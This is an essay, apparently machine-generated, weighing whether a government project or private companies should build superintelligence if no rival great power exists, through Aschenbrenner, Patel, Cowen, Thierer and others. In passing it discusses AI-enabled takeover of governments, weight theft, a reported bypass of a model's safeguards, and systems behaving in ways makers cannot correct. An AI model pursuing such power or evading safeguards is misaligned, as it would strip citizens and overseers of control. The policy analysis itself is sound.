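# Should a government or private companies build superintelligence if no rival great power exists?

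## The question and the world it assumes

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Nobody has built it yet, but several private companies are trying to, and most of the leading ones are American. People who want the United States government to take charge of the work usually argue that leaks, delays and scattered effort are too risky with China close behind. Whether the government should take charge is much less clear if no such competitor exists.

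In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke to a former OpenAI safety researcher who was just publishing *Situational Awareness*, an essay series predicting that the American government will end up running the development of superintelligence. Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether he would still want a national project, or would prefer the private path, if there were no China. The only other contenders would be countries such as Iran and North Korea, which might in theory get there but were "not on our heels".

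Aschenbrenner's reply had two parts, which support different answers. First, he said the security problem would remain. Russia would still exist, and even with smaller computing clusters it could use the technology to make bioweapons or swarms of mosquito-sized drones. Saudi Arabia and Iran would try to get it to use against each other, and so would India and Pakistan. He saw no way to stop the technology from spreading to everyone at once without the kind of security a government project would bring.

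He then conceded that he would have seen "more scope for less government involvement" if AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people) had arrived in 2005, when American hegemony was at its height. But he thought 2005 was a unique moment, because at almost any other time in history there would have been a great-power competitor.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, asked whether China was "load bearing" in Aschenbrenner's argument, and took the answer to be "not really on security". That seems right, but Aschenbrenner never said how much the rest of his case depends on China. "Less" government involvement than a full national project could still be a great deal. Later in the interview he said that beating China was "just one of the goals", the other being to get through a very dangerous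 period. So the case made by the best-known advocate of a national project depends partly, but not entirely, on the race.

Hegemony, the word he used for 2005, is a position in which one state is strong enough to set the main rules that other states live under. The United States then had no peer competitor, meaning a state able to match the leader in military power (and, for present purposes, in AI) within a short time. Szayna, Byman and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Peer Competitors*, a study for the research organisation RAND, add the "proto-peer", a state that is not yet a peer but could become one. Writing near the height of American dominance, they called the possible arrival of a peer probably the Pentagon's most important long-term planning challenge. They also warned that the leader could make an enemy of a neutral power by confronting it too hard, or help a competitor grow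 faster by being too accommodating. A world without a peer may not stay that way, and China in 2005 was a proto-peer on any reasonable reading.

### Who commands

The choice between government and private companies has more than two options, because governments can involve themselves in AI to very different degrees. The lightest involvement is ordinary regulation, where companies own their systems and decide what to build within the law. President Biden's 2023 executive order was close to this. It required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results, but it gave officials no veto. A government can also pay for particular systems and attach conditions. It is more involved in a partnership, where the state and the companies run something together. Its involvement is greatest when it owns the laboratories and employs the researchers.

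In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that his own proposal need not look like "literal nationalization". It might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. He still calls this "functionally a project of the national security state". He notes in a footnote that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his version is "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

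Ownership is a poor guide to how much control a government has over a company. In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would take a 9.9 percent stake as a passive owner, with no board seat or governance rights. At US Steel, a special stake gives the government a good deal of say. According to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, the Trump administration used that stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

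Who commands the project matters more. Someone has to decide whether a training run goes ahead, whether the finished system goes on sale, and what it may be used for. Someone also has to hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them has the system. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, makes the same point and treats outright seizure as only the extreme end of a continuum.

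Two American disputes in 2026 show how far control of an AI system can be separated from ownership of the company that built it. Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified government systems while ruling out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back. A military customer can argue that a supplier should have no veto over lawful uses. Some months later, the government temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because of a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Neither dispute was about who owned Anthropic, and in the second, according to the Cairo Review, it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

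A national project is the development of the most advanced AI under the direct command of one government, whoever formally owns the assets. On the private path, companies keep their ownership and make their own decisions, subject to law. Under soft nationalisation, which covers much of the range between these two, the government controls companies through contracts, licences, security rules and orders, without taking ownership. (The R Street Institute also applies the "soft" label to equity stakes.) By these definitions, Aschenbrenner's joint venture is a national project even if all its shares remain privately owned.

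The definitions also make the disagreement between the two men look narrower than it first sounds. Aschenbrenner told Patel that they were really debating "the form of government involvement". Patel partly agreed. He would accept government help on security and a rule that companies must consult the president's national security adviser before launching the next big training cluster, as long as many companies stayed in the field. But a project directly inside the military would worry him very much.

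### What the missing rival changes

The first effect of removing the rival great power is that officials no longer have to hurry. Aschenbrenner gives an example of the decisions he expects them to face. Some safety measurements look ambiguous, and officials wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Without those reports, the choice is not agonising, because officials can take the three months.

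Without a rival great power, the fear of losing also disappears, because no other state could build superintelligence first and impose its own order. An official or chief executive who wants to skip a test, or to keep information from the public and Congress, can no longer claim that the race requires it. The risk of theft may still justify keeping the weights and methods secret, but not everything a project does.

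Without a rival such as China, companies would still compete with each other, and Situational Awareness includes the worry that this competition could push all of them to rush through the most dangerous stage. The only difference is that a government that slowed them down would not be giving a foreign enemy the lead.

Most of the dangers people associate with superintelligence remain even without a rival great power. A system can behave in ways that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. A user can make a pathogen with a system that works as intended. Whoever controls the system, in the White House or a boardroom, can use it to escape oversight by courts, voters or shareholders. Spies can steal it, and weaker states can build their own later, perhaps with less care.

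### Three versions of the premise

"No rival great power" can describe at least three different worlds, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

1. A secure monopoly: no other state can build superintelligence, or steal it, within any period worth planning for.
2. A long lead: other states could build it, but they would need years.
3. A fragile lead: no other state is a great power, but some could build a dangerous system soon, or get one by theft.

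Patel asked about a long lead. Aschenbrenner first described a fragile lead, threatened by Russian spies and Gulf rivals, and only his remark about 2005 addressed Patel's scenario. This is probably why the exchange settles so little, although each part of his answer is reasonable for the scenario it assumes.

The versions support different conclusions. Under a secure monopoly, the only loss from waiting is the benefits people would have had sooner, which may be large if they include cures for diseases. A long lead gives the leader a limited amount of time to work on safety. The case for some kind of government involvement is strongest when the lead is fragile, though a state could protect a company's model weights without telling the company what to build.

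A long lead becomes fragile once somebody copies the leader's model weights, so which of these worlds the leader is in depends partly on its own security, as well as on foreign countries. Mowshowitz remarks that if China can steal the weights, the United States is always potentially in a close race, and that going faster on the software is pointless until someone fixes that. The same reasoning applies to a smaller thief, though a state with few advanced chips can do less with what it takes.

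### The distance from today's world

The real world of late 2026 does not fit any of the three. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, trail the best closed models on public sale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so the gap is about three months.

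That figure was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in early November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong release. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes, so the true gap between American and Chinese developers could be larger or smaller. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. Even the longest of these lags is under a year, and China is a great power, so the premise that no rival great power exists is false today.

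Removing China would not give the United States a secure monopoly either. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on the same date, and Iran can easily download it. Today's open-weight models are not superintelligence, and being able to download one is far from being able to build its successor. But if American companies kept releasing models that close to the frontier, the lead over weaker states would be short even without a rival great power.

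This premise is unrealistic, but it helps separate reasons that are usually given together. The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards taking over AI companies: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major development that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the technology, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the last clearly depends on a rival. Most of the R Street Institute's objections to nationalisation also don't depend on one. The institute, which favours free markets, argues that nationalisation would stifle innovation, breed cronyism, weaken America against its competitors and threaten free speech, and three of the four objections would still apply in a world with one great power. Some advocates of nationalisation already argue on domestic grounds. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We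 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while people's jobs and freedom are at stake.

It is harder to tell how much the security argument depends on China. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could ever protect its weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, and without China that standard no longer applies. But he also wrote that American laboratories were not clearly on course for security that would be "North Korea-proof", and North Korea still exists in Patel's hypothetical. Keeping out a weaker attacker could well take less government involvement than keeping out China.

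## The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly because of the risk of theft, but most of his other reasons concern who would hold power inside the United States. He never set them out as a formal argument, but the interview with Patel and the chapter in Situational Awareness contain roughly the following premises. The note after each premise shows whether it depends on China being a rival.

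1. Superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon anyone has ever had. (Does not need China.)
2. If development stays private, only two or three companies will get there, and possibly only one. (Does not need China.)
3. The head of such a company could have enough power to overthrow the government. (Does not need China.)
4. Democracies do not let private citizens hold weapons like that. They leave them to a government that courts, legislatures and voters can restrain. (Does not need China.)
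5. Superintelligence will squeeze about a century of military technology into a few years, which is too fast for ordinary regulation, so somebody has to be able to give orders. (Partly needs China, which is a large part of the reason for going so fast.)
6. Private companies cannot protect model weights from a determined state. (Partly needs China, because the answer depends on which state is trying to steal them.)
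7. Only a government can bring together the talent, chips and money quickly enough to win. (Needs China.)

Without a rival, the last premise no longer applies. Aschenbrenner had already partly conceded this when he told Patel that companies could probably pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster themselves, though it would be "tough" and slower. The first four premises would hold even if the United States were the only country on Earth.

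### Two or three companies

Aschenbrenner expects private development of superintelligence to be limited to a few secretive companies, though he thinks many of its supporters picture a large community of developers sharing their work. The computing clusters will cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and companies now keep secret the kind of methods they used to publish. A company that is six months ahead may have no real competitors. Its chief executive might not even need the staff to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. He therefore calls the private path "a radical bet on a private company CEO as the benevolent dictator".

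Patel replied that a modern fertiliser manufacturer could have blown up ancient Rome, but nobody today depends on fertiliser manufacturers being kind. Aschenbrenner answered that a fertiliser manufacturer cannot overthrow the US government, while a company with superintelligence plausibly could. Both points seem right. The manufacturer is harmless because others have modern technology too, so the comparison works only if no AI company gets far ahead of everyone else.

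So far no company has gained a dominant lead. Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models to trail the best models by a couple of years, but the leading one is only about three months behind. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the best models "largely perform and behave similarly". But the leading open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one is about six months behind, a gap Aschenbrenner thinks could be enough for one company to dominate. Assuming China is not a rival therefore makes such dominance more plausible, because it also removes some of the companies' closest competitors.

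### The state's monopoly on force

Aschenbrenner mainly compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. The US federal government holds all the country's nuclear weapons, and laws, courts and elections are supposed to control the government. Americans do not keep the weapons in check by giving each state its own arsenal, and the chief executives of AI companies do not own any. He calls the government's "having the biggest guns" an enormous achievement of civilisation.

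Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Landfrieden, or "land peace", of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories. In the Middle Ages a nobleman or town with a grievance could lawfully wage a private war, called a feud. Emperors and princes proclaimed land peaces to limit feuding in particular regions for a few years at a time. In 1495 an imperial assembly at Worms banned feuds permanently, and the emperor set up a new court to hear the disputes. As he puts it, if someone from the neighbouring town committed a crime, you no longer started a battle between the towns.

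The example supports Aschenbrenner's case less well than he thinks. The emperor never had a monopoly on force. The princes kept their own armies, the court relied on them to carry out its judgments, and some knights went on feuding for decades. But armed parties now had to accept a common court, and a supporter of several companies under one shared authority could cite that just as easily. A modern state with a single army is a better example of what he has in mind.

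Other critics reject the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), points out that states could control nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium, whereas anyone who steals model weights can copy them endlessly. This is a serious problem for a plan to stop the technology from spreading, but it matters less to who should control it at home, since a weapon that is easy to copy is no safer in private hands.

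Patel objected that a bomb does one thing, while superintelligence would be more like 100 million extra copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, which nobody would propose nationalising. Patel would worry only if one power got all the copies. Aschenbrenner said he would worry anyway, because they would all arrive within a very short time.

Aschenbrenner also argues that American checks and balances have lasted more than 200 years, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He means November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign. Aschenbrenner calls this reasoning "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions over new designs. Dubach objects that Burke also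 distrusted sudden change, and would have preferred improving company governance and expanding the state's role more slowly. That objection is stronger without a rival, because no foreign emergency would justify the haste. It is also far from certain that the old checks would hold against a president with superintelligence.

### A century in a few years

The premise about speed at first seems unrelated to China. Aschenbrenner asks listeners to imagine armies going from bayonets and horses to tanks and fighter jets in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a few years after that. Attackers may have the advantage during such a period. For example, someone could release a thousand different synthetic viruses before anyone had found a general defence against viruses. He thinks a government must manage that period, and that things could settle down once defences catch up.

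Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command because he expects weekly decisions based on evidence that nobody fully understands. He describes regulation as relying on years of expert consensus, but in Situational Awareness he allows that it "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly".

That concession matters a lot in a world without a rival, where the leading country can largely choose its own speed. If a government can make companies spend an extra year on each step, it may not need to command them at all. It would still need the power to stop them, because companies racing each other will not slow down on their own. A slower schedule also gives weaker states more time to build their own systems. But the case for an emergency chain of command is much weaker if the government can avoid the emergency by ordering a slower pace.

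### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his proposed joint venture would resemble Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government paid private companies to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines. The companies would sign contracts, or the government would claim their computing power under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide the money, and the Senate would ideally confirm the people in charge.

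Patel thought Warp Speed was really a private effort that the government had permitted. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the government had also promised in advance to buy large amounts of vaccine. Officials did not run the vaccine companies' research, though. If the purpose of a national project is to keep any chief executive from commanding a weapon like superintelligence, paying companies and leaving them in charge does not achieve it. The contracts would have to give officials the final say over training and use, a power they did not need for Warp Speed.

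Aschenbrenner says companies in the project would eventually sell civilian products, while military uses would stay with the government. He compares them to Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber during the Second World War, then the B-47 and B-52 for the air force, and later used what it had learned in the 707 passenger jet.

Patel asked what "later" meant, since nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb but all the uses of superintelligence would be available at once. He also asked why a project that already had robot factories and decades of new science would still trade with anybody outside it. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know and that it would "be rough."

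Delaying civilian uses is harder to defend when there is no rival. Aschenbrenner puts military uses first because the country has to survive a dangerous period, but the danger is smaller without another great power. Officials then need another reason to delay a medical advance, such as the risk that the same system will help someone make a pathogen.

### The merger that has not happened

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition. Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that none of those three things had happened, although many of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had done well.

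The laboratories were still separate companies in December 2026, though their dealings with the government had grown. In October, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed resources to a consortium supporting the government's AI science programme (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). They joined as partners and kept control of their laboratories. Relations between the government and Anthropic had been openly hostile for part of the year, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to UMass's *Ethan Zuckerman*, a summary of the scholar's magazine column.

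Other proposals in Washington were about money. President Trump wanted Americans to have shares in AI companies, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it. Altman reportedly suggested that AI companies give the government a 5 percent stake in their businesses (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake of that size would not let officials decide what a company trains.

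The forecast's deadline has not passed. Even if the forecast fails, Aschenbrenner could still be right about what the government should do, because governments often fail to do what they should, and he expected this one to act late and clumsily.

However, the forecast matters to one of his arguments. He says that if a project is inevitable, it should start early, while there is time to organise it properly. If no project is coming, that argument no longer applies, and he has to show that a project is better than the alternatives. He would also have to show this in a world without China, because he thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories was fairly likely to be a major part of what triggered the project.

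### Taking the companies from their owners

On the left, the case for a takeover starts from the wealth and power of the companies' owners. Ackerman made it in November 2025 in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an issue of his newsletter Forever Wars, and returned to it in the autumn of 2026. He argues that only the state is powerful enough to oppose the billionaires who control AI. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls this "a sovereignty question" and says the owners should get no compensation. He wants to avoid what France did in the 1980s, when it paid huge sums to the owners of companies it nationalised.

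Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act. When the AI boom collapses and the companies ask for help, he argues, the government could set contract prices so low that they nearly amount to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. He admits that the law has limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. He suggests restoring that power, and even packing the Court if necessary.

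Ackerman would have the same reason to act without a race, but his method partly depends on one. He wants to use the companies' own claims about national security against them, and many of those claims are about China. Without China, the companies would have less reason to call themselves vital to the nation's defence, so he would have fewer such claims to use.

The left disagrees about public ownership of AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI comes from the collective work of humanity, so the public should own it. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI is a weapon against workers, whoever owns it. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories that no longer try to build AGI, but only if the financial markets reject the companies. So some arguments for public ownership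 are also arguments against building superintelligence, and do not support the project Aschenbrenner describes.

### Who may put everyone at risk

Another argument for public command is that almost nobody has agreed to the danger that AI companies may be creating. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If that is even roughly right, a company that trains a more powerful system is putting everyone in danger.

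This objection rests on John Locke's argument in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people give a legislature power over them on trust and keep the right to remove it if it betrays that trust. Citizens can vote out a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company, who answers to a board and to investors.

Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar complaint in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), asking whether a handful of billionaires will determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, a response from the same month, agrees that the question is urgent but rejects his proposal that the public take half the companies' stock.

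This argument is stronger in a world without a rival. A president with a rival can say that if America does not build superintelligence, China will, so voters have no real choice. Without a rival, not building it is a real option, at least for a while, and it is reasonable to insist that elected officials make the choice.

But Locke's principle requires public control only over the decision whether to build superintelligence. Congress could decide whether anyone may build it, and on what conditions, and then let companies do the work. Supporters of a national project also have to show that the law cannot keep up with what happens inside a company, and that claim again depends on the premise about speed.

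A government project could also fail Locke's test. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, so voters had no chance to object to it. Aschenbrenner says the United States probably should not repeat that secrecy, and it would have less excuse for it without a rival.

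## The case for private development

Patel mainly fears that a government will have exclusive control of superintelligence. He thinks the best protection is for companies to sell AI to everybody while it is still improving. The following summary of the case for private development combines his arguments with those of economists and free-market writers.

1. A government already has a monopoly on force. Sole command of superintelligence would also give it most of the country's ability to invent and produce things.
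2. Governments treat their citizens well partly because they need what citizens make and earn.
3. A government that gets superintelligence, robots and factories before anyone else would no longer need those things.
4. If companies sell AI widely at every stage, ordinary businesses and people gain ability together, and nobody gets that far ahead.
5. Competing companies find more good uses for a new technology than officials do.
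6. The best reason to accept so much state power was to stop a worse state from getting there first.
7. A government project would be slow and badly run, so America would lose its lead.

Premise 7 is about losing a race, so it does not apply without China. A slow project would then only delay the benefits. Premise 6 supports private development only when there is no worse state to stop. The first five premises do not depend on a rival.

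### What winning was for

Patel asked Aschenbrenner why the United States wants to beat China at all. Patel's own answer was that Americans don't want a top-down authoritarian system to win. But if the only way to prevent that is to put the most important technology under a top-down government at home, he said, "what's the point?" He compared the plan to Britain going to war to protect Poland, only for the Soviet Union to occupy half of Europe at the end of the war. Similarly, he said, rushing AI to save the free world might create an "American AI Leviathan".

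While China is in the race, Aschenbrenner can reasonably answer that an American government with too much power is better than the Chinese Communist Party with too much power. Without China, he cannot defend the project as the lesser evil. But he also wanted to get through a dangerous period, and a government might be good at that even without a rival. "Top-down" is also a broad term. The US Army is top-down, yet elected civilians command it and it has never ruled the country. Patel's argument about bargaining power gives a reason to think that superintelligence would be different.

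### Why a government might stop needing its citizens

At present the American government cannot do much without other people's work. It taxes their wages and profits, borrows their savings, and buys its weapons from private companies. This dependence gives citizens bargaining power beyond their votes.

Suppose a national project builds superintelligence and doesn't release it. The system designs robots, the robots build factories, and the factories turn out more robots and power stations. By the time officials are ready to release civilian versions, the project can make almost everything for itself. People outside it still have the old economy, which Patel expects to be "chump change" by then, so he asked what they would have left to trade.

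Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, but it does not guarantee anyone a living. Suppose a machine makes 100 meals an hour and costs a dollar an hour, including the value of whatever else it could have made in that time. A person who makes two meals an hour can sell them to the machine's owner for no more than two cents.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government can fund itself without relying on its citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia relies largely on oil revenue, charges its citizens no income tax on their wages, and holds no national elections. Norway also has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one long before it found the oil in 1969. Norway's example supports Aschenbrenner's trust in long-established institutions to restrain the government. It is uncertain whether such institutions would survive a much larger increase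 in the government's financial independence.

A bigger problem for Patel's conclusion is that a company with superintelligence, robots and factories would not need customers either. His argument is against anyone getting all three first, so it supports private development only if companies release their systems early and widely.

### Everyone at about the same time

Patel expects AI companies to stay private and sell what they build, though regulators would make them improve their security and their systems would refuse to help people make bioweapons. McDonald's, JP Morgan and "some random startup" would all get AI workers, and the benefits would spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution. The government would then be dealing with a population that also had powerful AI.

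Aschenbrenner also expects AI to be widely available, even under a government project. He thinks it would be "super valuable" for companies to publish open-weight models two years behind the best ones. So he and Patel partly disagree about how old the public's version should be. But Aschenbrenner expects a century of technical progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, a two-year delay would equal forty years of progress at the old pace, as if the public had the technology of 1986 while the government had that of 2026. Patel's worry about bargaining power would then apply almost in full.

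Patel's comparison with 100 million extra John von Neumanns also depends on no single power controlling them all. Human geniuses would choose their own employers, and they could resign, talk to a journalist or vote. A hundred million copies of one AI model would run on computers that one company controls and, if the training worked, would do what the company told them, which is close to the situation Patel said would concern him.

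Aschenbrenner answered that the arrival of superintelligence would be like the rise of China "multiplied by 100", and very fast. This comparison reintroduces a rival power. Americans worry about China's growth largely because another government directs it, and would feel differently about a billion new engineers at home. But his point about speed holds without China. Courts, police forces and professions take years to learn how to deal with a new kind of power, so they might cope with 100 million geniuses who arrived over fifty years but fail if the same number arrived in one year.

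### Officials and entrepreneurs

Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, Adam Thierer made the economic case for private development. He calls markets "a discovery process" because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many companies try and customers decide. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, so officials probably would not have picked them.

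His best historical example is Alfred Kahn, an economist President Carter brought in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn had written in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. He found this confusion so entrenched at the Board that he helped abolish the agency.

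However, the airlines were private companies under heavy regulation, so the example is stronger evidence against soft nationalisation than against a government laboratory. Airlines can also recover from their mistakes, for instance by dropping a new route that loses money. Trial and error is much less suitable for a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

Thierer also fears for free speech. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and Thierer expects officials with a stake in AI companies to put similar pressure on what models tell people. This argument is stronger without a rival power, because people who distrusted the government's model would be less likely to find an equally good foreign one.

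In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) cites the Soviet Union as a warning. Its economy grew quickly at first, then stagnated because it could not adapt to new technologies. But Frey has the same doubts about corporate concentration in Silicon Valley, so his history gives little support to private development by only two or three companies.

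### Cowen's two arguments

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued for private development both with and without reference to China. The argument without China is one paragraph in *A simple model of AI governance* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). Cowen trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, "regardless of which administration is in power". But he expects that a government with no say would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants permanent, limited government interference that helps somewhat with safety and leaves officials feeling they have some control.

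Some of that interference already existed. In another column from the same month, excerpted in Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen describes "off the books" regulation, in which the big AI companies keep national security officials informed and the threat of formal rules makes them careful. He thought this had worked fairly well but could not last forever.

The version of the argument in which China is a rival appeared in The Free Press on 15 March 2026 as *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to its subtitle, the government may be tempted to slow AI down but "our enemies won't". TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) reports Cowen's argument that private companies built the strongest models even in China, that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software.

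Slowness matters much less without a rival. Poor management could still lead to careless testing or weak security, which would be problems even without a rival. The point about pay is less convincing against Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture, which could leave researchers on their companies' payrolls.

In the closing passage of his column, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and mentions the Vietnam War. He thinks the United States might behave worse the more freely it can act. This argument does not depend on an arms race, since the United States would be freer to act without a rival great power than it is now.

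### Electricity had no Manhattan Project

Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast often point out that governments did not take over most of the technologies that armies depend on. In the United States, private companies developed and spread electricity, which every tank and missile factory needs, and the armed forces buy it like any other customer. Much the same is true of steel and computers. The Defense Department funded the early internet, but universities did most of the work, and it was never a secret weapons programme.

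Governments could leave the electricity and jet engine industries alone because the military secrets come late in production. Many countries can generate electricity and some can build jet engines, but they cannot make a B-2 bomber without its blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee almost the whole production process. If AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons, the armed forces can buy the same models as everyone else and keep only their own tools and data secret.

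That seems to describe much military AI so far fairly well, but it fits superintelligence badly. A system that far exceeds the best experts in nearly every field could presumably work out the secret final steps by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* similarly argues that nobody needs to worry much about winning a race if AI is "just another technology", and that the difficult cases are those in which it is not.

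Electricity reached everyone only with the government's help. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American farms still had no power because companies saw little profit in running lines to them. Federal loans then helped farmers' cooperatives build the lines. The comparison supports private development, but it does not show that private companies will serve the whole public without government intervention.

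### Whether there would be a real market

The most serious objection to the private path is Aschenbrenner's point that very few companies can build the best systems. Most of the "thousands of entrepreneurs" Thierer writes about use models that somebody else trained. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) calls the contest between the leading American and Chinese companies "a classic example of oligopolistic rivalry", meaning that a few large sellers are competing for one market. Without the Chinese companies, there would be even fewer sellers. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

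A few sellers may be enough to keep prices low. In the simplest economic model, two companies with identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. But Patel's case also requires that no company can overpower the others or the government. He seems to accept this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), where he rejects both pure private control and pure government control, and relies on political norms backed by competition between several powers. If no other state is a serious competitor, most of that competition has to come from companies.

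Private development therefore needs several companies with similar capabilities. Patel told Aschenbrenner that he would worry about one company having a one-year lead, but also about a president having one. If a company does pull ahead, the government could split it up or make it license its methods to competitors, and it would have less reason to hesitate without China as a rival. But more companies would then hold secrets that somebody could steal. If the government cannot restore competition, private development becomes the bet on one chief executive that Aschenbrenner described.

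The argument also depends on gradual progress, because if progress is fast enough, even a six-month lead could be decisive. Patel conceded in 2024 that Aschenbrenner might be right if superintelligence came within a year of AGI, but he wanted more evidence before taking a step he considered irreversible. His expectations have since moved much closer to that scenario. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that automated AI research will produce a huge amount of progress in a single year, and that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

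Researchers disagree about how likely such a jump is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the alignment researcher's view, which is that there is a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government. If Christiano is right, Patel's old comparison with a fertiliser manufacturer may not hold for much longer.

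These forecasts are for a world where great powers are racing. Without a rival, a government could slow the companies down, but it would need powers that Thierer would probably oppose, since he objects to licensing and extensive reviews as well as to public ownership. Anyone who expects very fast progress has to give up either Thierer's version of private development or the hope that ordinary competition will restrain the companies.

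Finally, the public needs cheap access to systems that are not far behind the best. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as methods improve and computing power gets cheaper. Ball points out that it becomes cheaper for criminals too. This condition also partly depends on progress being gradual, because a year's wait is harmless only while progress is slow.

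Access can also fail because a company keeps its best system for its own use, or because customers can't afford enough of it. A shopkeeper who rents ten AI workers is better off, but has hardly any bargaining power against a company that runs a hundred million. The government could require companies to sell access on fair terms, or pay for computing power that the public can use, much as it lent money for rural power lines. If it did neither, Thierer's points about innovation and free speech would still give some support to private development, but Patel's argument that it protects people from concentrated power would fail.

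## The case for private companies under shared control

Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive could have sole command of superintelligence, and Patel fears that a government could. But different people can hold the rights to own a company, direct its work, block particular decisions and take its profits. Several proposals divide these rights so that neither officials nor executives have all of them.

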